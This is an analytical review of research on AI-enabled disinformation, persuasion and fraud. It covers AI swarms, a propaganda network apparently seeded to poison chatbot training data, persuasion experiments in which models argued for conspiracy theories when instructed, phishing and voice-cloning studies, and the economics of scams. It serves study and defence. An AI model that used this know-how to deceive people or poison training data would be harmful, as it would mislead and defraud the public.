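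Much of the article is forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say they separate documented trends from projections, and they call the harms to democracy "conditional claims that may materialize". The documented part includes the DC Weekly experiment, laboratory work in which language models changed people's beliefs, and research on groups of cooperating agents. The article mostly describes what whole swarms could do to infiltrate communities and shift opinion. Schroeder and Badji (2026) wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* in October 2026 that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They don't count AI-assisted writing or centrally controlled sets of fake personas as swarms. Their study is a near-future scenario, based on Mali and Ethiopia, for countries in conflict, where the sceptics' evidence from rich democracies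 is least useful.

Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which has copied its articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. They infer that the sites are meant for the programs that collect training text for language models. If chatbots then repeat the articles' claims, the network reaches people without having any followers. The sites' design makes this explanation plausible, but we can't tell from it how often chatbots repeat the claims.

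The two sides also interpret the same history differently. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a campaign on Twitter in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that findings like this show people exaggerate the power of such campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues attribute the weak results to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. The concentration of the audience seems to support Kapoor and Narayanan, because more posts would not have helped much if the same few people still saw most of them. AI accounts would also have to break into communities that the Russian trolls never reached.

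A swarm's success could also make its posts harder to spread. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if feeds fill with machine-written posts, users and algorithms may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Employers on Freelancer.com similarly relied more on reputation after cover letters became less useful. New accounts would then struggle to get noticed, whether a person or an agent ran them. Platforms have mixed incentives to stop swarms, because they lose money if people give up on their feeds, but fake accounts also inflate the activity figures they sell to advertisers.

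### How far AI-made posts travel on X

If distribution is the hard part, AI-made falsehoods should spread about as far as other falsehoods from similar accounts. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) provides some evidence from 91,452 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025, all with a Community Note that raters had found helpful. Using the notes, a language model classified about 5% of the posts as AI-generated.

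| | AI-made posts compared with other misleading posts | Same comparison, allowing for account, media type and month |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8% more | 10% more |
| Reposts | 21% more | 11% more |
| Likes | 49% more | 34% more |

Drolsbach and Pröllochs call the AI posts "substantially more viral", which seems strong for a 10% difference in views. By these figures, AI posts were about 5% of the sample and received about 5.4% of its views. People clearly liked them more, perhaps because 30% were about entertainment, compared with 17% of other posts. But in a smaller sample, the AI posts remained more viral after the researchers controlled for topic and tone.

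The adjusted figures may understate how much AI helps. Posts with a picture got 30% more reposts than posts without media, and posts with a video got 54% more. AI can supply a picture or video to someone who has no suitable footage, but the adjusted comparison removes this advantage by design, which may be why the gap in reposts is larger before the adjustment. The labels are also imperfect. Human reviewers judged that AI had generated 75% of the posts labelled AI-generated and 22% of the posts labelled not AI-generated, and they often disagreed with each other. Labelling errors mix the two groups, which usually makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

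Account size matters to the argument about distribution, but the paper seems to contradict itself on it. Its abstract says that AI-made misinformation is more likely to come from smaller accounts. In its results, however, the accounts behind AI-made posts average 950,660 followers, against 585,671 for the others. Both statements could be true if most of the AI posts come from small accounts and a few very large ones raise the average. But the averages don't support the idea that AI lets unknown people reach a large audience. If anything, they suggest that AI fakes did well when posted by people who already had one.

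These data also show little sign of swarms. The accounts that posted AI fakes were more than eight years old on average, a year older than the rest, and had fewer misleading posts each in the sample (1.55 compared with 2.78). But an operator can buy old accounts. Volunteers also don't write notes on posts that nobody sees, so the sample is better evidence about fakes that found an audience than about how many failed to find one.

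### What two exposed campaigns relied on

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two covert campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose operators had used ChatGPT. The operators of the Russian campaign ran a supposed research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), these employees seem to have produced most of the institute's original content.

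Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In one report, they said they had posed as Lima's education authority and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the controversial nationalist Stepan Bandera. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The hoax needed a false email address and a good understanding of what would annoy Poles. OpenAI warns that the operators sometimes took credit for unrelated events, which makes their reports poor evidence of impact.

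The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. They also had ChatGPT write batches of social-media comments. OpenAI rated each effort on a scale from 1 to 6 for how far an operation breaks out to a wider audience:

| Activity | Who or what did the work | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian research centre | Unwitting local staff, with ChatGPT for internal reports and some forgeries | Press coverage, fact checks and official denials | 5 |
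| Iranian articles | Operators, with ChatGPT to polish articles and draft pitches | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Iranian comments | ChatGPT, in batches | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |

The two Iranian efforts are useful to compare because the same people used the same tool on the same subject. The comments were easy to mass-produce, but almost nobody noticed them. The articles reached readers because editors accepted them, and one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Across the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is good support for Kapoor and Narayanan's view.

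But ChatGPT probably helped the Iranians get past the editors. Bot Mutiny quotes Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who thought AI had made their writing seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Editors who reject clumsy English make falsehoods harder to spread, and a fluent pitch is more likely to get past them. AI also helped with the spreading in another Russian campaign, built around a supposed think tank that published a "sovereignty index". According to OpenAI, that campaign mainly used ChatGPT to write social-media posts promoting the site's articles.

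OpenAI says the two October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". But it can only observe people who use its models and get caught, and an operator who wanted to run a swarm could avoid its attention by using an open model. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to describe its product's role in propaganda as small.

Some people buy an audience. Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, investigated a company that took over legitimate news sites and filled them with AI-generated articles credited to invented writers. Its owners say the sites get 50 million page views a month. They still had to pay for distribution, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. But an established site is worth more to a buyer who no longer needs to pay a newsroom to fill it, and the same would be true for a propagandist. Cheap production can therefore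 make it worth paying for readers even if they cost as much as before.

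## How well AI-made deception works on people

A reader of one of these AI-filled news sites may not notice that a model wrote the articles but still disbelieve them, or may believe them and never act on them. Noticing that content is AI-made, believing it and acting on it are separate outcomes. People can mistake a synthetic clip of a cat for a real one without forming a false belief that matters to anyone, and an essay can change a reader's mind even if she knows a machine wrote it.

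### Whether people notice

In most detection tests about half the items are real, so guessing gets about 50% right. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants. Accuracy was 56.1%, only about six percentage points better than guessing. It reached 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve people's performance. An earlier meta-analysis of 56 papers, not limited to faces, is titled *As good as chance*.

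Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that yielded 34 estimates of how accurately people detect AI-made text, images and voices. Only 8 were reliably above 50%. This count understates people's ability, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of people and ignored how many items each person judged. For example, two raters of applications to a physical therapy course spotted AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but by this method they do not count as reliably better than chance. The comparison between media is more useful than the overall count. All three estimates for voices were reliably above chance, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text.

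There is strong evidence that most people cannot tell AI-written text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions were written by a person or by AI, and got 50 to 52% right. People who use language models for writing every day are an exception and do well. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers rated machine-written and human-written news almost identically, and small open models did as well as GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore switch to an open model to avoid monitoring and still produce text that sounds about as human.

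Newer picture generators do not always fool people more often than older ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators. When people judged one picture at a time, they were correct about 57% of the time for StyleGAN2, from 2020, and about 78% for GPT-5. The newer faces often looked too perfect, while StyleGAN2's mistakes were in small details such as mismatched earrings. But the researchers used the pictures as generated, and a forger can discard the ones that look too polished.

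Guo and colleagues also trained people to spot fakes, and the benefit had not faded noticeably five months later. Lessons about one generator's faults worked best, raising accuracy on GPT-5 faces from 82% to 94%. But someone looking at a stranger's profile picture does not know which generator might have made it, and so does not know which lesson applies. A general lesson did not change accuracy on GPT-5 faces, and it lowered accuracy by about 7 points on faces from another recent generator.

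People do better with voices. In one study Ramos reviewed, Korean listeners were right 75% of the time. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people did better than chance with both faces and voices, though, as the title indicates, skill at one does not carry over to the other. Listeners in these tests know that some of the voices are fake, a warning Deborah Del Mastro did not have when she answered her phone in Martinez.

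People may be much better at recognizing a chatbot when they have been warned that they might be talking to one. In another study in Ramos's review, 21 women held text conversations with either a person or a chatbot. Those who knew in advance that their partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. The sample is tiny, but if the difference is even half that size in general, detection tests greatly overstate how alert people are when nobody has warned them.

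### What "near chance" means for video

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed people silent five-second clips of public speaking, some real and some from seven recent generators. People recognised only 52.6% of the AI clips as fake, but they recognised 76% of the real clips as real, so they called a real clip fake only 24% of the time. The researchers describe the 52.6% as near chance and say in their subtitle that we cannot tell fake from real anymore, but someone guessing would call both kinds fake equally often. These viewers could partly tell the difference, and when in doubt they assumed that a clip was real.

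The table below shows the same comparison for two other tests. In one, a study from Ramos's review, university lecturers judged German academic prose. In the other, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026, *Synthetic Realities*) showed 87 people 36 clips made in different ways.

| Material | AI items that people called AI | Real items that people called AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video animated from a still image | 79% | 36% | 43 points |
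| Public-speaking video | 53% | 24% | 29 points |
| German academic prose | 57% | 36% | 21 points |
| Real video that AI extended beyond its frame | 49% | 36% | 13 points |
| Video from a written prompt | 43% | 36% | 7 points |

Video generated from a written prompt is the hardest kind to spot here. It is also the easiest to make, because the forger needs no footage, whereas cheapfakes are limited mainly by the need for it.

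People seem to know roughly how badly they do. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, asked 973 Americans to judge 18 silent clips of everyday scenes such as cooking. On average they expected to get 62% right, and they did, but they ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high compared with others. People who were overconfident in their individual judgements also said they were more likely to share the clips. This is only a correlation, and people who like sharing videos may also tend to feel sure of things.

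### Articles and conversations that change opinions

In 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues published an early experiment comparing AI-written propaganda with real propaganda. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the first demonstrations that AI-written messages can persuade. The AI-written articles in the DC Weekly experiment were also persuasive, raising agreement about as much as the copied articles did. Both experiments tested articles, which can't respond to readers, but the largest experiments since then have mostly tested conversations.

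In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instructed 19 language models to argue for a particular side on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. For the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, the researchers estimate a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

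These points measure agreement, so a 9.4-point effect does not mean that 9.4% of people switched sides. Talking to GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. This implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points, which is most of the effect.

Personalisation added very little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. This suggests that micro-segmentation, one of Ferrara's seven shifts, is a weak reason to worry about political persuasion. It could still matter for fraud, which can involve other kinds of personal detail, as when Del Mastro's caller asked whether her daughter had panic attacks.

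Models were more persuasive when they gave people information. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than those simply told to persuade, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra effect. But the models became less accurate as they made more claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

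The false claims may have been a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded better than accurate ones once they controlled for the total number of claims. When they told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up evidence, it was no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

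In a companion study published in *Nature* in December 2025, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The conversations changed people's preferences more than television-style video advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. But the field experiments that Simon and Altay cite suggest that advertising itself has little effect. Two political scientists quoted by Nature Asia (2025) noted that the models spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

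*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI did as well as human communicators at changing people's attitudes and behaviour, but worse at changing their intentions. On that evidence, AI's main advantage for a propagandist is the lower price that Musser calculated.

### Whether true arguments have an advantage

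If people respond to information, liars might be at a disadvantage, because there is more good evidence for true claims than for false ones. The strongest support for this hopeful view comes from *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which examines why talking to an AI makes people less confident in conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a model then argued against it. In the standard version, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale.

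The researchers then changed one feature at a time. They told some participants that the model would try to change their minds, presented the exchange to others as a debate, and roughly halved the length of the model's replies for a third group. None of these changes made a detectable difference, though the experiment could not have detected differences smaller than 6 or 7 points. Telling the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning was the only change that clearly mattered, reducing the fall in belief to 3.8 points. In a second experiment, with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and by 11.8 after a single tailored message. It fell by 1.4 among people who had talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

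Even committed believers respond to evidence, and the conversation need not be long or friendly. But the model always argued for the truth, or at least against the theory. The experiment shows that arguments with evidence persuade people better than arguments without it, but it does not show how well invented evidence would work.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly told the model to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

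| Model and instructions | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage on average unless the model was told to be accurate. Participants could hardly check a dozen factual claims during a chat. They also rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the conspiracy theory. One participant was 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and 99% sure after talking to GPT-4o.

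Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When the model rebutted its earlier false claims in a second conversation, belief fell by 19.2 points, leaving people more sceptical than they had been at the start. The person worried about aircraft ended with a belief of 10%.

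This design comes close to providing the measurements that Tarsney's definition of deception requires. If belief after the correction approximates the considered view, participants began about 6 points from that view, and the false arguments moved them to about 19 points from it. The approximation is rough because an AI was also persuading people during the correction.

Instructing the model to use only accurate claims cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds, partly because in 15% of conversations it did not argue for the theory at all. But belief still rose by 4.6 points on average, since a model can mislead people by choosing suggestive true facts and leaving out the context. A fact checker checking each claim in such a conversation may find little to correct.

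GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory it was told to promote, even when it was allowed to invent evidence, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions, but a propagandist could still choose one of the other models, or an open one. The participants were also undecided, so nobody has yet shown that a chatbot can talk firm sceptics into a conspiracy theory as well as it can talk firm believers out of one.

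### When people know that it is AI

Labels are a common proposal for dealing with synthetic content, and the European Union's AI Act requires them for deepfakes. Gallegos and colleagues tested labels on text by showing 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift, although 92% of the people who saw one believed it.

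Ignoring such a label can be sensible, since the researchers had corrected the factual errors and a good argument is no worse because a machine wrote it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a similar result with 955 people, who became less confident in their conspiracy theories whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. A propagandist may gain more by hiding a model's political bias than by hiding that it is an AI, since people are less persuaded by models they see as biased (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*).

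A fake video confession can persuade people even after they are told it is fake, although a viewer who knows this has no reason to count it as evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake of an invented local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In their second experiment, 86% of people who saw it without a warning thought Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 47% of those who had just read that it was a deepfake and 10% of those who watched a version in which noise covered the incriminating words.

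Some of the 47% may have distrusted the warning, but across three experiments, about half of the viewers who had seen a warning and said they thought the video was fake still relied on it. One experiment used a different story, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports later experiments in which adding a voiceover that questioned the witness's honesty did not make the warning work any better.

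Clark and Lewandowsky admit that the fiction may explain part of the effect. Viewers knew almost nothing about Carter apart from the video, whereas they would know much more about a real politician, and they may have answered the question as if it were about a character in a film. The groups were also small, with 34 people seeing both the fake and the specific warning in the second experiment. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that a label completely cancels the effect of a fake.

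Fakes can also affect what people remember. InternetUA's *Вплив діпфейків* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes research by Pattie Maes's team at MIT in which people looked at photographs and later saw either the originals again or versions edited with AI. Those who saw the edited versions misremembered the originals more often and were too confident in their mistakes. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with labels on some of the pictures to learn whether labels protect memory.

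### From belief to action

The last of the conspiracy experiments shows the clearest gap between believing and acting. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a social-media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Among people who heard the case against the theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. People who heard the case for the theory believed it more, but the share willing to post in its favour rose by only about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could be due to chance, and by less with Gemini.

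The researchers suggest that people are careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs gained from a chatbot may spread less than true ones. But concern for reputation wouldn't stop people from acting on those beliefs in private. Someone who has come to believe that a vaccine is dangerous, for example, can skip the appointment without telling anyone.

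Nobody in this experiment posted anything, and most of the other research on persuasion also measures only opinions or intentions. InternetUA mentions a study in which deepfakes and AI-written texts convinced people that invented political scandals had happened and made them less willing to vote. Saying that you might not vote is easy, and people often don't do what they say they will. Actual behaviour is easier to observe in fraud, where the victim's payment leaves a record.

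### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Persuasion experiments have an attentive audience, which propagandists usually lack. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could have stopped after two exchanges and kept their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. That suggests they found the conversation interesting, but they had already signed up for a survey. Outside a survey, few people may want to spend nine minutes arguing about rail policy with a stranger or a machine.

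Suppose a campaign's chatbot shifts users' opinions by about 10 points, as in the laboratory, 40% of that shift lasts a month, and 1% of voters talk to the chatbot. After a month, average opinion across the electorate has moved by 0.04 points. Reach matters far more than persuasiveness here, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. A propagandist would do better with short messages that people see without seeking them out, since a single message keeps most of the effect of a conversation. But someone scrolling through a feed may skip the message after one line.

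Participants usually knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia warns that the results might differ in real political settings. This knowledge probably matters less than how much attention people pay. In *Just the Facts*, people who knew the model's goal changed their minds about as much as people who did not.

Most experiments also expose people only once. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) notes that detection studies mostly record first impressions and overlook the effects of feedback and repetition. Those effects may matter, since readers in *Can Humans Tell?* improved over their first 15 to 20 judgements, then got worse after about 30 and increasingly called everything fake. A person scrolling through a feed can pass 30 posts in a few minutes. Repetition might also strengthen a false belief, as propagandists who use copypasta hope, but the large persuasion experiments did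 not test that.

People in laboratory studies also judge alone, whereas online they can read the comments or ask someone. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies a Reddit forum where users work out together whether a picture is real. In an election, both sides can use chatbots, and their effects on belief may partly cancel out. A correction can completely undo the effect of a false argument, but in the experiments it came immediately, from the same source, and addressed exactly the claims the person had just heard. Real corrections often come late or reach people other than those who heard the false claim.

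A deceiver who can keep those competing messages away, as the callers in Martinez did, gets much closer to laboratory conditions.

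## Fraud and impersonation

Easier deception should do more damage in fraud than in politics. A propagandist has to change thousands of minds to swing an election, while the callers in Martinez only had to fool one family. Fraudsters can reach victims directly by phone or email, without needing an algorithm or an editor to pass their message on. They can make a living from the few people who believe them, and they soon learn which stories bring in money.

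### When an approach pays

An approach to a possible victim pays when

*p* × *G* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain from a success and *c* the cost of the approach. If one approach in 10,000 succeeds and brings in $500, each is worth 5 cents on average. At 44 cents, Musser's average for a short post written by a person, the fraudster loses 39 cents every time. At 1 cent he makes 4.

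Dividing the cost of each approach by the gain from a success gives the success rate at which the fraud breaks even. For a gain of $500, that is about one in 1,100 at 44 cents and one in 50,000 at 1 cent, so the lower cost makes it worth writing to people who will almost certainly not fall for it. It also makes smaller sums worth stealing. At one success in 10,000, the gain has to exceed $4,400 if each approach costs 44 cents, but only $100 if it costs 1 cent. *ScamGPT*, by Swartz, Marwick and Larson, mentions a woman whose son paid $750 after a fake call saying she had been kidnapped. She was most upset by how little the callers had asked for.

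As fraudsters send more messages, though, people grow warier and the success rate falls. The profit disappears once the rate reaches one in 50,000. By then everybody gets far more fraudulent messages, but the number of victims may have grown by much less.

### Talking to people who never pay

Bulk email cost almost nothing long before ChatGPT, so the cost of the first message can't have been what held fraudsters back. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley examined what happens after that message in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*. He argues that it helps scammers that most people find emails from supposed Nigerian princes ridiculous. Everything after the first email takes time, money and effort, as Neatorama's *Why Nigerian Scammers Say They're From Nigeria* (2012) put it, and many of the people who reply to a believable story will never pay. A ridiculous story puts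 these people off before the scammer spends time on them.

Suppose a fraudster sends a million emails and each victim loses $500. A conversation takes 20 messages, which cost $8.80 if a person writes them at 44 cents each and 50 cents if an AI agent writes them at 2.5 cents each. The 2.5-cent figure is the lower of the earlier estimates for a diligent agent.

| Opening story | Replies | Victims | Income | Profit if people write the answers | Profit if a model writes them |
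|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | $5,000 | −$3,800 | $4,500 |
| Far-fetched | 100 | 8 | $4,000 | $3,120 | $3,950 |

Only a far-fetched story makes money when people answer the replies to a scam, but a plausible one does better when a model answers them. The plausible story's two extra victims are people who would have laughed at an email from a Nigerian prince. Because the fraudster no longer has any reason to sound absurd, everyone else loses a useful warning.

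Herley also found that when potential victims become ten times rarer, the number a fraudster can profitably find may fall a thousandfold, unless he gets better at telling them apart from everyone else. He can only learn to do that by finding many victims. If conversations cost him little, he could talk to everyone and learn as he goes.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps beginners send the Nigerian emails because they can't come up with anything better, and mostly fail. That is quite possible, but it makes little difference here, since a model can write a beginner a better story and keep replying to the victim.

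People were probably still doing much of the talking in investment fraud in 2025. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, investment fraudsters often use AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each target. But the report also attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud largely to gangs in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. Swartz and colleagues describe workers who talk to targets for 12 to 18 hours a day, using AI to translate and tailor the messages. If software could do the whole job, the gangs would have much less reason to keep prisoners. A gang that doesn't pay its workers also saves less by replacing them than Musser's wage figures suggest.

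### Whether people click

In phishing, an attacker poses as someone trustworthy and sends messages to get a click, a password or a payment. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to its recipient, which used to take a person's time.

The best-known early result comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), which divided 101 people into four groups. Of those sent an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails written by AI, and 56% for emails written by AI with a person's help. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same rates, so it is also evidence about the models of 2024.

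With about 25 people in each group, a measured rate of 54% means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 35% to 73%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, whereas the AI wrote a different one for each person. The experiment therefore showed that AI could match a good general email, but it didn't test whether AI could match emails by a person who had studied each target.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) made the harder comparison on the 7,741 staff of a German university.

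| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the AI-personalised emails, but that divides by emails sent, while their other rates divide by emails delivered.)

The researchers conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, which is probably an overestimate. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most of those who got a generic one had none, and these two groups of staff may treat email differently. As a check, the researchers sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. Going by the rates for those groups, about 7% clicked on the AI's generic email and 5% on the human one. Measured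 against these rates, personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about one and a half to two. This is still a large effect, and much larger than personalisation had on political opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The difference may be because people click on an email only if it seems relevant, whereas people in a survey have already agreed to listen.

More information about the targets did not make the AI's emails work better. Among staff with the most public information about them, 6.3% clicked, compared with about 12% of the others.

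The human writer, a senior security researcher, had more than twice the AI's click rate but needed about seven minutes per email. The AI's emails cost about 3 cents each, or 29 cents per click. Even at $9.53 an hour, the top of Musser's range for trolls, the researcher's emails would have cost about $4.60 per click, and a troll on that wage would be unlikely to write as well. So the AI was by far the better investment, even though its emails drew fewer clicks. If each victim pays $500, a fraudster paying 29 cents per click makes money when more than about one click in 1,700 leads to a payment.

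Nobody measured that last step. Czybik and colleagues counted clicks, and a person who clicks may still close the page when it asks for a password. Absolute click rates also depend heavily on the setting. In another large study of AI-written phishing, which they cite, more than 30% of people clicked at some organisations, particularly smaller ones. At the German university, everyone had received a warning and training material a week before the emails began. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives this preparation and the researchers' use of simple models as reasons to expect a larger effect elsewhere. The university also let the emails bypass its spam filter, but this probably made little difference, because the filter caught only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

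Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for attackers who target many people. They based that figure on a model of the attackers' costs and income, and nobody has observed such profits.

### Cloned voices

The same rule applies to phone fraud. A call with a cloned voice that takes three times as much work as a randomly dialled call pays better if it succeeds more than three times as often.

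Swartz and colleagues count virtual kidnapping among the new kinds of fraud that voice cloning has made possible, although Valerie Sobel's case shows that it predates voice cloning. The FBI reports that victims lost over $5 million in 2025 to distress calls, in which somebody imitates a relative in trouble. That is about 900 times what Deborah Del Mastro lost. The FBI discusses these calls in its chapter on AI but doesn't say how many callers used a clone.

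Impersonators also apply for jobs. The FBI describes online interviews in which the candidate's lips don't quite match the voice, or a cough is audible but not visible on screen. They usually want access to the company's computer network, so the reported loss of almost $13 million from AI-related employment fraud may leave out most of the damage.

### The Hong Kong video meeting

The most cited fraud happened at the British design firm Arup, and Hong Kong police described it in early 2024. At each step, the fraudsters got past something that should have stopped them.

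An employee received an email directing him to a confidential video call. He found it suspicious, but was relieved when he saw several of the company's senior executives on the call. Joining felt like a way to check the email, but the email's sender had also set up the call. According to Ferrara, the fraudsters had put the meeting together from publicly available video and voice recordings.

Seeing several colleagues on one call also made it seem genuine, because the others would presumably have noticed if one executive had been an impostor. Here a single group of forgers had faked all of them, so their agreement was not evidence that the call was genuine.

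After the meeting, the fraudsters followed up with routine office instructions and approvals. The employee made 15 transfers to several accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million). No one checked any of them by calling an executive on a number the company already had. Ferrara argues that the firm's controls had come to rely on a familiar face and voice as proof of identity, though no one had decided that they should.

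This case is weak evidence for the argument that AI does harm by making deception cheap to produce in volume. With $25 million at stake, a gang could spend $100,000 on each attempt and break even if one in 250 worked, so the price of AI hardly mattered. Such a gang could have afforded skilled forgers for years, but no forger could make several executives appear live on a call. AI supplied a new kind of impersonation that combines two of Ferrara's layers, false identity and false interaction.

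### What the official figures say about AI

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, and losses were $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. It also counted complaints related to AI, which it had not done in the two previous years. There were 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses.

| Type of crime | Losses in 2025 | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
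|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

In business email compromise, fraudsters target a company's payments, often by posing as a boss or supplier. The Arup fraud cost nearly as much as all the AI-related cases of this crime that Americans reported in 2025, which shows how much one successful fraud can distort a total.

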